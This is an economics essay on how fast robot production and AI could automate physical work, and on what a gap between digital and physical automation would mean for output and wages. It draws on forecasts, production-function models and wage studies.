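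The manufacturing figures are real data, but the speed-up from better management is a guess, and without it the estimated doubling time is two years. The note is also inconsistent, since the main text suggests a doubling time on the order of a year while an appendix gives "a few years". Even a few years would be a sharp change, because the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. There are precedents for such fast growth, though, as solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years.

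### An economy that copies itself

Factories can't double unless the industries that provide their steel, electricity and roads grow too. Binder accounts for this with input-output tables, a method that the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. The tables record what each industry buys from every other. For example, the entry for aluminium includes electricity and ore, and the entry for aircraft includes aluminium. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry holds. In 1945 Leontief used such tables to project America's steel needs in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

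The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. The idea is easiest to see with a single industry that makes everything, including its own machines. For each dollar of yearly output, let *a* be the materials that it uses up, *d* the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, and *k* the value of the equipment that it needs. If the industry reinvests everything left over, its growth rate is

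*g* = (1 − *a* − *d*) ÷ *k*

Suppose that materials take 50 cents of each dollar and replacements take 10, which leaves 40 cents. If each dollar of yearly output needs 80 cents of equipment, then *g* = 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5 a year, and the industry doubles every ln 2 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 1.4 years. (These numbers are invented.)

With many industries, *a*, *d* and *k* become tables **A**, **D** and **K**, and output becomes a list *x* with one entry per industry. The equation becomes *x* = **A***x* + **D***x* + *g***K***x*, which means total output has to cover materials, replacements and new equipment. Von Neumann's maximum is the largest *g* at which some mix of industries can grow together without any industry running short of inputs.

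Binder applied this to the 2017 US tables, the latest available, which cover 402 industries, and added robots and computer chips in place of the workers. The resulting economy doubles its output about once a year. Tables for other rich countries give similar results. When construction time is included, the modeled US economy still doubles in well under two years. Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four fifths of what it makes, and because more factories would be of little use without workers to staff them.

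If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. If it gave up fossil fuels at today's costs, its doubling time would be closer to two years. In a pessimistic case, with $300,000 robots and ten times as much computing for each worker replaced, Binder estimates just over two years if factories run at their present intensity. But Binder thinks the one-year figure is conservative, because production methods designed around human workers suit robots poorly.

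The tables are good evidence of how much steel and electricity a factory needs, but they contain no evidence about whether anyone can build the robots that replace workers in the calculation. The one-year result therefore describes what could happen after machines can do nearly all physical work, and doesn't help to predict when they will be able to.

Even then, growth would start slowly, because today's economy makes plenty of restaurant meals and few machine tools. A simplified model from Binder shows how much this matters. Investors put a share *s* of the economy's output each year into a new robotic sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate *g*. If each dollar of yearly output needs *k* dollars of capital, total output has doubled after

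*t* = ln(1 + *gk* ÷ *s*) ÷ *g*

With *g* = 0.6 and *k* = 3, the wait is about 4.5 years if 13% of output is invested and about 12.5 years if only 0.1% is. The wait less than triples when investment falls by a factor of more than 100, because the new sector soon funds most of its own growth.

Binder also ran a fuller version with 71 industries. In it, electricity generation, which is slow to expand because power plants need a lot of capital, doubled in about four years and then again in another two. Robot production went from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. So if the gap is measured by scale instead of cost, it would include several years of building on top of the time needed to develop good enough robots. Companies could do some of that building before the robots were fully capable.

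### From 50,000 robots to 100 million

Actual production figures give a more direct idea of the wait. Liao (2026), in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*, reports that the bank Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of China's shipments for the year from 28,000 to 50,000. Starting from 50,000, the numbers grow as follows if yearly production doubles or triples every year:

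| Year | Made that year (doubling) | Total made (doubling) | Made that year (tripling) | Total made (tripling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 2028 | 200,000 | 350,000 | 450,000 | 650,000 |
| 2030 | 800,000 | 1.6 million | 4.1 million | 6.1 million |
| 2033 | 6.4 million | 12.8 million | 109 million | 164 million |
| 2036 | 51 million | 102 million | – | – |

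The total passes 100 million around 2036 with doubling and around 2033 with tripling. Counts of the starting figure differ, but it has little effect on these dates. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report a Chinese industry committee's count for the first half of the year that is almost twice what some other firms found. If the true starting figure were 100,000, doubling would reach 100 million only a year sooner. Wear also has little effect. Even if every robot lasted just three years, about 90 million of the 102 million would still be working in 2036, because most of them would be new.

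The growth rate matters far more, but it is limited by what factories can supply. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) find that humanoid production has been doubling every six months. They call the trend anomalous because it began from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. The component in shortest supply is the precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong motion a joint needs. A humanoid uses 20 to 40, and current world output would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year. In the table, the doubling scenario exceeds that ceiling in 2030 and the tripling scenario in 2029.

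Denain and Rivière expect the ceiling to rise. In their scenario, robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027. Chinese companies can build a factory in six to nine months, while most Western countries need two years or more, so construction would take up much of 2028. By the end of 2030, they think, production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Doubling from 50,000 gives less than the achievable range, and tripling gives a little more. They assume that ordinary people run the expansion and that robots don't help build the factories, so the real limit could be higher.

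Manufacturing alone would therefore not keep the gap open for decades. But robots would have to be useful for their number to reach 100 million, because demand from dance shows and research laboratories will run out long before then. The table does not account for this.

### What forecasters expect

Cotra and Lee, whose debate about robot bodies and brains came up earlier, also estimated when AI will be self-sufficient, with no need for people. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

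They disagree surprisingly little about manufacturing. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million to a billion cost-effective robots, and yearly doubling would reach 100 million in about ten years. When Cotra asked whether a clear trend of yearly doubling would be worth extrapolating, Lee agreed that costs fall predictably once mass production has begun. Lee is unsure when anyone will have a robot worth mass-producing, one durable enough not to need factory repairs every week for problems like a worn-out elbow motor. Lee also suspects that some human abilities, such as a finger's ability to heal after a cut, may depend on biology that engineers can't yet imitate.

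Cotra's shorter forecast assumes that companies automate physical and digital work in parallel and that AI becomes much more intelligent in general. An AI that learns quickly from textbooks and its own mistakes would not need specific training for every odd job. Cotra also allows that AI might not need robots, because very intelligent AI could direct laboratory work and develop tiny self-replicating machines based partly on biology. Lee doubts that such technology would come quickly.

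There is also disagreement about the last few tasks. Lee expects machines to do 95 to 99% of many jobs while a person does the rest, and notes that the remaining work is scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs someone, that person has to be there. Binder thinks leftover tasks would slow growth less than people expect. If humans still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and Binder expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then.

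Both could be right, because Binder is discussing how much the economy could produce and Lee is discussing whether it could run without people. But Binder's arithmetic depends on a former accountant being able to get to the mine and learn the job, so scattered or highly skilled tasks would slow growth sooner than a 20-fold expansion suggests.

Other forecasts use different definitions. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). In a 2025 interview with Patel, he expected AGI to take about another three decades. Full automation and AGI aren't exactly the same thing, but the two forecasts suggest that his view changed a lot in less than two years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Erdil's opponent in the 2026 discussion, thinks AI research is slightly more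 likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and expects AI to overcome many of its present limitations soon afterwards. If he is right, robot designers would have superhuman help almost immediately, although the factories would still take time to build.

The largest recent survey of experts covers only digital work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when most of its panel would agree that AI outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of prediction, had a median of 2047.

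A forecast of the gap needs dates for digital and physical work from the same person. Subtracting the experts' 2050 from Erdil's 2040 would give a gap of minus ten years, but those dates come from people who disagree about AI in general, and the survey sets a much higher bar than AI doing most digital work. Lee came close to giving such a forecast, suggesting that AI might be able to run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or longer before robots could do everything people can at a reasonable cost.

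The length of the gap also depends on when AI becomes able to do most digital work. If that takes until the 2040s, robot makers will have had another 15 years or more to improve hands, batteries and gearboxes, and the gap could be short. If it happens in 2028, the hardware will still be immature. People who expect AI to advance very quickly therefore have some reason to expect a longer gap, unless they also think AI will quickly solve the hardware problems.

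Forecasting platforms have questions that address robots more directly, although some draw few forecasters. On Metaculus (2024), 53 forecasters put the first reliable, general household robot at August 2032, with a range from 2029 to 2038. The estimate for a robot that can change a nappy was July 2041, nine years later, which suggests that forecasters don't expect a "general" household robot to handle all childcare tasks. A separate Metaculus question gives August 2032 for general-purpose robots that can build a small house on their own. It seems odd that this is the same month as the estimate for reliable housework, and only a few dozen people contributed.

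The change over time is more informative. In October 2025, forecasters gave a 45% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030. By July 2026, 112 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* put the chance at 74%. Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) had an estimate of about 3.5 million household humanoids sold before 2031, from only 23 forecasters. That is between the 2030 totals in the table above of 1.6 million with yearly doubling and 6.1 million with yearly tripling.

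Brooks, who doubts that humanoids will learn dexterity soon, also argues for patience because technologies such as domestic electricity and container shipping took more than 50 years of continuous use at scale to reshape the world economy. Binder replies that people have taken up generative AI faster than they took up personal computers or the internet, and that a capable AI worker would fit into a business more like a new employee than like a new kind of machine. This seems right for software but is less convincing for robots, which need charging points, spare parts, safety approval and floor space. Even if robots took more than 50 years to transform the economy, though, they could become cheaper than human workers at most physical tasks long before then, which would close the gap as defined by cost.

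### Evidence that would change the forecasts

One useful test is whether software updates make existing robots much more capable. If a humanoid built in 2026 can do twice as many jobs in 2028 with the same motors and hands, Cotra and Binder are probably right that poor control was the main obstacle. If each improvement needs a new body, Lee's longer timeline looks more plausible. An early check will be possible in 2027, by which time Erdil expects AI to control robots at roughly human speed in simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry.

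Repair records would be better evidence of progress in physical automation than demonstrations. The most useful numbers are how many hours a robot works between failures, how many hours it lasts before wearing out, and how many robots one technician can look after. Companies rarely publish these numbers, but repeat orders are a rough substitute. A warehouse that tries ten humanoids and then buys a thousand has presumably found them worth the cost.

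Cotra and Lee would disagree about what it meant if specialised robots spread through factories, mines and power plants while humanoids remained a novelty. Cotra would count this as progress towards self-sufficiency, and wants somebody to map the whole chain of work that keeps AI running and track how many people it still needs. Lee would take it as a sign that people were still essential, because specialised machines usually need someone to load and fix them. Lee would treat a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, as evidence of a shorter timeline. Humanoid shipments did rise rapidly in 2026, but few of those robots were replacing workers.

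## Output and wages while only digital work is automated

Suppose AI learns to do all digital work cheaply while robots stay about as useful as they were in 2026. Companies could then get as much programming, accounting and design work as they wanted, but would have no more electricians or nurses than before. Under plausible assumptions, output would grow by a factor of anywhere from 1.5 to more than ten. The range is wide mostly because nobody knows how well extra digital work can substitute for scarce physical work. In the standard model, the assumptions that produce the most growth also give workers the smallest share of it, so wages don't necessarily rise in proportion to output.

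### A ceiling on output

Economists often study this kind of problem with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output:

*Y* = [*a* · *D*ʳ + (1 − *a*) · *P*ʳ]^(1/*r*)

Here *Y* is total output, *D* is digital work, *P* is physical work, and *a* is the weight of digital work in today's economy. The exponent *r* depends on the elasticity of substitution *s*, which measures how easily one kind of work replaces the other: *s* = 1 ÷ (1 − *r*).

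Two examples from Matthew Barnett's 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, farming and textiles, show why it matters whether *s* is above or below 1. As American farms became more productive, people didn't want proportionally more food, and farming shrank to 1 or 2% of the economy. When powered looms and spinning machines made British cloth cheap, sales grew so much that textiles became a larger part of the economy. Digital work would become a smaller part of the economy if *s* is below 1, as farming did, and a larger part if *s* is above 1, as textiles did.

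To find the effect of unlimited digital work, choose units so that *D*, *P* and *Y* all equal 1 today. When *s* is below 1, *r* is negative, so *D*ʳ shrinks towards zero as *D* grows. The digital term disappears and leaves *Y* = (1 − *a*)^(1/*r*), which is the same as

maximum output = (1 ÷ (1 − *a*))^(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*))

Epoch AI counts about a third of tasks as digital, which gives *a* = 1/3 and 1 ÷ (1 − *a*) = 1.5. If *s* is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and output can never exceed 1.5 times today's level, however many AI programmers there are. If *s* is 0.8, the exponent is 4 and the ceiling rises to 1.5⁴, or about 5 times today's level. The last column of this table shows what happens if all the displaced digital workers take physical jobs.

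| Elasticity *s* | Highest output if nobody changes jobs | Highest output if all digital workers take physical jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.0 times today's | 1.5 times today's |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | 5.1 | 7.6 |
| 0.9 | 38 | 58 |
| 1 or more | No ceiling | No ceiling |

The ceiling rises more than sevenfold as *s* goes from 0.8 to 0.9, and no one can measure *s* that precisely. The formula is therefore more useful for showing what people disagree about than for predicting output. If the elasticity is low, most of the benefit would also come early. At *s* = 0.5, ten times as much digital work raises output by 43%, and unlimited further digital work raises it by only another 5%.

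Some economists think the elasticity is below 1. Jones and Tonetti, who measured how much automation has contributed to American growth over the past 70 years, assume this for tasks in general, which means total output stays finite even if some tasks are done in infinite amounts. The history of computing fits this assumption. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* points out that spending on computers remains modest, even though they have improved enormously over 50 years and are now everywhere. If computing had been an easy substitute for everything else, its share of spending should have grown as its price fell. But this is weak evidence about AI that can do all digital work, because until recently computers could do only a small part of it.

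### When office workers take physical jobs

People who lost their jobs to AI would have a strong reason to look for physical work. If a third of all workers do digital jobs and they all switch, the physical workforce grows by half, from two thirds of all workers to the whole workforce, and the output ceiling also rises by half. This is the most favourable case, since it assumes that former digital workers become as good at physical work as the people already doing it.

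The same formula gives wages. In a competitive market, physical workers earn what an extra hour of their work adds to output, which is

physical wage = (1 − *a*) · (*Y* ÷ *P*)^(1 ÷ *s*)

With unlimited digital work and *s* = 0.5, *Y* ÷ *P* rises to 1.5 times its old level, so the wage rises to 1.5² = 2.25 times its old level. This holds whether or not the office workers switch to physical work, because once digital work is unlimited, output grows in proportion to physical work. The result overstates the gain to workers because the formula leaves out the vans, tools, buildings and land that office workers who switch would have to share with existing physical workers.

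### One task in 20

Binder argues that production could grow 20-fold while people still did one task in 20. This assumes that the elasticity is close to 0, the strictest case in the table, and that everyone who needs to change jobs succeeds. Production can then grow by a factor of at most 1 ÷ (1 − *a*), which is 20 when *a* = 19/20.

Early in a long gap, the same arithmetic gives a much smaller increase in output. If people still have to do two thirds of tasks, freed workers can raise output to only 1.5 times its original level. If robots later take over half of the physical work, a third of tasks remain and output can reach three times its original level. So the argument works well near the end of the gap but helps little at the start.

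Even once all digital work is automated, output growth depends heavily on how many of the freed workers can switch to physical work. If only half switch, the physical workforce grows from 5% of the total to 52.5%, and output can grow to at most 10.5 times its starting level. If a fifth switch, the limit is 4.8 times.

The remaining 5% would also consist of many separate trades, each of which would have to grow 20-fold. In lift repair, for example, if each qualified mechanic could train two apprentices at a time and training took four years, the number of mechanics would triple every four years and reach 20 times its starting level after about 11 years. An economy that doubled every year would need that many in a little over four years. Better training could narrow the gap, and engineers might have automated lift repair by then, as Binder expects. But the trade that expanded most slowly would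 limit overall growth, so the average across trades would be misleading.

### Barnett's estimate

Barnett used the same type of production function to estimate how American output would change if AI automated remote work. Barnett assumed that 34% of tasks are remote, that AI multiplies the amount of remote work by 100 to 1,000, and that about half of the displaced workers move into other jobs. With an elasticity of 0.5, output roughly doubles. With an elasticity of 10, it grows more than tenfold, which Barnett considers more likely. Over a decade, a doubling means growth of about 7% a year, and a tenfold rise means more than 25%.

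Without the job changes, the formula's low estimate would be about 1.5 times today's output instead of 1.9. In the high case, the formula gives between 30 and 300 times today's output, depending on how much digital work AI adds. Barnett thinks a tenfold rise is probable and doesn't rule out a hundredfold one.

Physical workers would gain more if the elasticity is low. By the wage formula above, their pay rises by a factor of about 2.3 when the elasticity is 0.5. When it is 10 and AI adds a thousand times as much digital work, their pay rises by a factor of only about 1.7 while output rises by a factor of 300, and the owners of AI receive more than 99% of all income. When digital work can easily replace physical work, the economy becomes rich but physical workers have little bargaining power.

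Barnett's main evidence for a high elasticity is the pandemic. About a third of American workers switched to remote work in 2020, yet output fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, partly because millions of people stopped working altogether. Barnett argues that output should have fallen much more if in-person work were hard to replace. Fitting the production function to American data since 2008 gave an elasticity of 12.9, although Barnett says to take the exact number with "a huge grain of salt".

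Barnett's second source was studies of how easily employers substitute between skilled and unskilled workers. A review of 682 such estimates found that most were between 1 and 3, but concluded that the true value was probably closer to 4 because journals tended to publish the lower estimates. The pessimistic value of 0.5 comes from how readily people substitute other goods for food, which is only loosely comparable to production.

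The pandemic is poor evidence for this question. The tasks that moved online were the easiest to move, and government spending propped up the economy during the shift. More importantly, analysts working from home did the same work as before, while nurses and warehouse staff kept going in. The pandemic therefore didn't show how well the country could manage with much more digital work for each hour of physical work.

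Barnett considers a related explanation, that output held up because far more than a third of tasks can be done remotely. Barnett thinks the conclusion would still hold because AI could then replace even more work, but it holds only partly. If 60% of work were digital and the elasticity were 0.5, output could reach at most 2.5 times today's level before anyone changed jobs, which would be a huge increase but far less than tenfold.

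### A bottleneck that today's data can't show

An elasticity measured today describes small changes around the present mix of work, but Barnett applies it to a 100- to 1,000-fold change. Suppose a clinic sees 100 patients a day, 30 by video and 70 in person. Half of the in-person patients need a physical examination, and the rest come in out of habit. If the clinic hires a few more video doctors, each can fully replace an in-person doctor, and an economist would conclude that the two are almost completely interchangeable.

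If the clinic now has unlimited video doctors, it can see at most 200 patients a day, because its in-person doctors can examine only 70 and 35 in every 100 patients need an examination. Output doubles and then stops growing. The elasticity is extremely high until the clinic runs out of patients who don't need to come in, then it falls to zero, and no one could have predicted that drop from the early data.

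A whole economy can adapt in more ways than a clinic can. People might spend more on things that AI makes cheap, such as films or legal advice, and less on things that require physical work. The clinic example means that the 12.9 figure is not evidence against a sharp fall in the real elasticity, though the example doesn't prove that the elasticity will fall sharply. The low estimate therefore seems safer than the high one, but even it assumes that half the displaced workers find useful physical work.

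### Intelligence saturation

If a million former office workers joined the building trades tomorrow, they would have to share the existing excavators and scaffolding, and each would get less done. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), by the neuroscientist Konrad Körding and the labour economist Ioana Marinescu, models an economy that includes this crowding. The economy has two sectors. The intelligence sector covers everything people can do virtually and combines workers with AI. The physical sector combines workers with machines and buildings. Workers move freely to whichever sector pays more.

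The theory is named for the idea that extra intelligence helps less and less when physical means are fixed. Körding and Marinescu, in *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, compare this to baseball. A smarter batter would hit more balls, but some would still be out of reach or too fast for any human arm. In the model, the diminishing returns come from setting the elasticity of substitution between the two sectors at 0.6. Nobody has measured this elasticity directly, so Körding and Marinescu used estimates of how easily American manufacturers substitute between workers and machines.

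Automation then affects wages in two opposing ways:

- The *scale effect* raises them. Cheap intelligence makes physical work more productive, for example when AI plans a restaurant's purchasing so well that the same cooks can serve more meals.
- The *reallocation effect* lowers them. Displaced workers crowd into physical jobs, where there are only so many machines to go round.

Under their main assumptions, wages are proportional to (*Y* ÷ *β*)^(1 ÷ *s*), where *β* is the share of workers in physical jobs. Wages therefore rise if output grows by a larger percentage than that share does. If automation raises the share from 30% to 33%, a relative increase of 10%, wages rise by about 8% if output grows by 15%, but fall by about 7% if output grows by only 5%. Once AI has taken every intelligence job, the share is 100%. If it started at 30%, wages end up higher than they began only if output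 has more than tripled.

In the main simulation, wages rise and then fall. Early on, AI takes over tasks where it adds a lot and few workers have to move. Later, automating each further task adds less, and the crowding gets worse. In Penn SP2's *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says*, Marinescu suggests that wage growth may slow once AI has automated about a third of cognitive tasks. That might not be far off, because Körding and Marinescu roughly estimate that earlier computers had automated about 14% by 2018.

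The rise and fall in wages is sensitive to the model's weights. Körding and Marinescu say they chose two of them, including the importance of the physical sector in total output, to illustrate this pattern. Raising the physical sector's weight from 0.20 to 0.35 makes wages rise throughout.

The main simulation also holds the amount of AI fixed while AI spreads to more tasks. When Körding and Marinescu instead let the stock of AI double every six months and take over all intelligence tasks within five years, wages rose quickly and then levelled off. Wages didn't fall even when AI doubled only every two years. They fell only when that slower growth was combined with an elasticity of 1.33, which makes the sectors fairly easy to substitute for each other. The supply of AI seems unlikely to stay fixed while AI spreads through offices, so the levelling-off looks like the better guide to a long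 gap.

Individual workers could still lose a great deal even if the average wage rises. A translator's pay could halve, for example. Körding and Marinescu assume that everyone is equally good at every job and can switch at no cost, but they acknowledge that laid-off workers often suffer large earnings losses in practice.

More machines and buildings would help, because each new worker would have more to work with. In the model, doubling physical capital raises the peak wage and makes the early rise steeper. But in practice physical capital grows slowly. Capital input in the United States grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, and Körding and Marinescu note that manufacturing projects worth over $100 million take more than two years to complete on average.

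The evidence for saturation is mixed. Even at their height in the 1990s and 2000s, computers and communications technology added no more than about one percentage point to annual growth, although chips were improving exponentially. This is a useful precedent, but those machines couldn't replace most office workers. Körding and Marinescu also cite surveys from 2024 in which generative AI saved about 1.4% of working time across the American workforce. Models have improved so much since then that this figure is a poor guide to AI's eventual effect.

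One reader of their article objected that AI could escape the physical limit by designing robots and the factories to make them. The paper answers that the two sectors can be relabelled as a "human domain" and a "machine domain". If robots take over some physical work, that work moves into the machine domain and the model still applies to the rest. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but the reassuring conclusion no longer holds, because the limit on output rises as the human domain shrinks. With an elasticity of 0.5 and no job changes, output can reach 1.5 times today's level when people do two thirds of the work and 10 times when they do a tenth.

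Körding and Marinescu think complete replacement is unlikely because complex robots are expensive and governments might regulate them. They point out that the average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 to about $20,000 in the 30 years to 2025. That is roughly 5% a year, whereas the price of a given AI task has been halving about every six months. However, the past price of robot arms may be a poor guide if the main limit on robots has been weak software. Saturation describes the economy during the gap, but the model doesn't predict how long the gap will last.

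### The compute cost of replacing a worker

Scarcity can raise pay only while machines can't do the work. Once they can, employers have no reason to pay a person more than the machine would cost. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo follows this idea to its end. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work if it has enough compute, and that the world's compute will keep growing. The amount of any task that gets done is

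*X* = *L* + *Q* ÷ *α*

where *L* is the human labour on the task, *Q* is the compute on it, and *α* is the compute that replaces one unit of labour.

Restrepo distinguishes two kinds of work. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work doesn't, and might include crafts or hospitality. As compute becomes abundant, it pays to automate every bottleneck, since leaving one to a fixed number of people would hold back everything else. After that, an hour of human work is worth only the compute that it saves:

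wage = value of a unit of compute × compute needed to replace the worker

If the chips that could do an hour of a translator's work would earn $3 on another job, the translator earns $3 an hour. People in supplementary work earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise companies would automate their jobs too.

Wages in this model level off while output keeps growing with compute, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. That share cannot exceed the share of the world's total computing that human brains supply. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a brain. At that rate, ten billion brains would supply 10²⁸, and once machines supplied 10³⁰, labour would get at most about 1% of income. The world's computers now have a peak capacity of around 10²¹, so reaching 10³⁰ is a long way off even with fast growth.

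Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AI, even if they were a tiny share of a huge economy. The proof uses a thought experiment in which a group of workers moves to a zone without AI and produces exactly what it used to. If the workers could earn more there than in the AI economy, the economy would gain from sending them, so an efficient market must already be paying them at least as much. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone needs land or energy that the AI economy would pay more for. Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that wages could rise or fall under transformative AI, depending partly on how important natural resources are.

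A long gap would come before this end state, so Restrepo's account of the transition fits it better. When compute is plentiful and the pace of automation depends on better algorithms, automation arrives in jumps, and people with skills that machines still lack can earn large temporary premiums. An electrician would keep that premium as long as machines could not do some essential part of the job. Once they could do every essential part, the electrician's pay would drop suddenly to the cost of using machines instead, since there would be no scarce task left to move to.

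Restrepo deals with physical work briefly, treating compute as a bundle that includes energy and assuming that computers can control whatever machines they need. But the cost of replacing an electrician would also have to include a robot. In the earlier example of a $30,000 robot, the hardware alone cost $10 for each hour of human work replaced, and repairs, electricity and compute would add to that. Once a robot could do an electrician's work, the electrician's pay could not stay above the total of these costs, so durable and cheap robots would matter more to an electrician's wages than cheap chips.

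### Bara's version with costlier physical work

Bara modifies Restrepo's model so that physical tasks take far more compute than cognitive ones, and some can never be automated. If machines can never do at least one essential physical task, labour keeps a constant share of income however much compute there is. In Bara's example that share is half, because digital and physical work have equal weight.

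Physical workers' share stays constant only because Bara sets the elasticity to exactly 1. If the elasticity were lower, their share would grow as digital work became abundant, and if it were higher, their share would shrink towards zero. Bara's paper therefore shows that labour's share need not vanish, but it can't show how large the share would be.

In the 92-year example described earlier, physical work can be automated with enough compute, so machines eventually take it over, and labour's share then falls to zero. The world starts with 10²² operations of compute a year and needs 10³⁰, or 10⁸ times as many, to automate all physical work. If compute tripled every year instead of growing by 22%, the wait would be ln(10⁸) ÷ ln 3, or about 17 years.

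The starting numbers look wrong, though. Bara gives the world's AI capacity as 10²² per second but then uses the same number as a yearly total, which makes it about 30 million times too small. The example errs in the other direction by including only 500,000 full-time workers, when the world has roughly 3.5 billion. With both corrected, the wait for physical work to be automated is about 50 years if compute grows 22% a year and about 9 years if it triples every year. By the same calculation, the world already had enough compute in 2025 to automate all cognitive work. It hadn't done so, which suggests that the limit was the quality of the algorithms.

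Bara's example also leaves out robot bodies. Replacing most of the world's physical workers would take at least hundreds of millions of robots, more than the yearly doubling described earlier would supply by 2036. So if compute did triple every year, a shortage of working robots would probably delay automation more than a shortage of chips.

### Pay and jobs up to 2026

AI could not yet do most digital work in 2026, so data on pay and jobs can test these models only weakly. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) compared 281 cognitive occupations between 2019 and 2025 by how much of each consists of carrying out work rather than judging it. In occupations heavy in execution, which should be the easiest for AI to take over, employment grew more slowly but average pay grew faster. Where the share of execution was ten percentage points higher, average pay grew by about 1% more.

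Higher average pay in those jobs doesn't necessarily mean the people in them are better off. If an employer lays off its junior copywriters and keeps the senior ones, average pay rises even if nobody gets a raise. The remaining work may also have become more demanding, or the people who can still do it may have become scarce. The pay data can't separate these explanations. A test using survey data on individuals found no effects on junior or senior workers.

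The pattern resembles a result in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026). In its model, total labour income can shrink because fewer jobs need people, while average income in the surviving jobs holds steady or rises. Adding artificial labour in the model lowers people's total income when that labour is a close substitute for human work and raises it when it is a poor one. Average pay is therefore a bad warning signal, and counts of jobs and hours would show trouble sooner.

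The models with a low elasticity predict that pay for electricians and carers will rise relative to pay for accountants, and that displaced office workers will start moving into the trades. *Execution and Evaluation* can't test this because it covers only cognitive occupations. The evidence from 2025 that Körding and Marinescu cite suggests the opposite, if anything. Physical occupations such as preparing and serving food were losing employment share, because firms that didn't use AI were growing more slowly than firms that did. In their model, automation can't reduce wages until the share of workers in intelligence jobs falls, so this was a sign that the harmful crowding into physical jobs had not begun.

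Labour's share of national income would be another test, because the models' predictions for it differ. In Restrepo's model, the share falls towards zero once AI can do every kind of work. In the simplest model with an elasticity below 1, it should rise as digital work becomes abundant.

In the United States, workers' share of income had been drifting down for decades before language models existed, so a further fall would not by itself show that AI was responsible. The simplest model also leaves out company profits and the owners of buildings and machines. The share can fall even when pay rises. If total income grows by 4% and pay by 3%, a share of 50% drops to about 49.5%.

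## Human workers directed by AI

The ceilings on output in the previous section hold only if an hour of physical work achieves no more than it does today. Even without robots, AI could help workers get more done in an hour by telling them what to do as they work. Wherever physical work limits output, doubling what each worker gets done would double the ceiling. Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought expect this AI-directed human labour to arrive before autonomous robot factories, because it needs only better software. They estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold, but the available evidence points to a much smaller gain.

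### From advice to instructions

An AI that knows a trade could direct a novice, who has the hands and sense of touch that robots lack. For example, a novice installing a heat pump could wear a phone that sends video to the AI. The AI would compare the pipework with the manual, tell the novice through an earpiece which valve to open next, and warn them if they reached for the wrong one. On a building site, the same cameras could show that the electricians were a day behind, and the AI could send the plasterers to another floor before they arrived to find the walls still open for wiring.

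Some of the technology for directing workers already exists. Some warehouse workers follow real-time instructions from a headset as they lift goods. *WeldAR* (2026) describes a welding helmet with a built-in headset that tracks the torch 90 times a second. A display warns the learner if the torch is too far away, badly angled or moving at the wrong speed. The tracking is fragile, though. In tests before the main study, it drifted at some point during a quarter of the welds.

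In 2026 tradespeople seem to have used AI mostly as an adviser. Iscenko and Strand (2026), in *Understanding the AI economy*, analysed 15 million interactions with Google's AI products and found that car and industrial mechanics used the products to interpret test results, trace wiring faults and check parts for wear. But nearly a third of heavily physical occupations showed no AI use, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

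### Average workers and the best ones

Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains: workers who are twice as productive, organisations that are three times as productive, and twice as many manual workers. The product is 12, which they round to about 10.

For the first factor, they cite a study of mostly manual jobs in which the standard deviation of output, a measure of how much workers differ, is about 20% of the average. Someone three standard deviations above average therefore produces 1.6 times as much as the average worker. A similar study gives 1.9. If output follows a bell curve, only about one worker in 740 is that good, so the factor is realistic only if guidance can bring nearly everyone up to that level.

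Some readers objected to the note's use of a bell curve, because the estimate could be far too low if a few workers are many times better than the rest. Another reader replied that most studies do find something close to a bell curve, except in elite knowledge work. A footnote to a different calculation in the note supports the objection somewhat. It cites a study in which workers three standard deviations above average were worth 25 times as much in dollars as the median worker.

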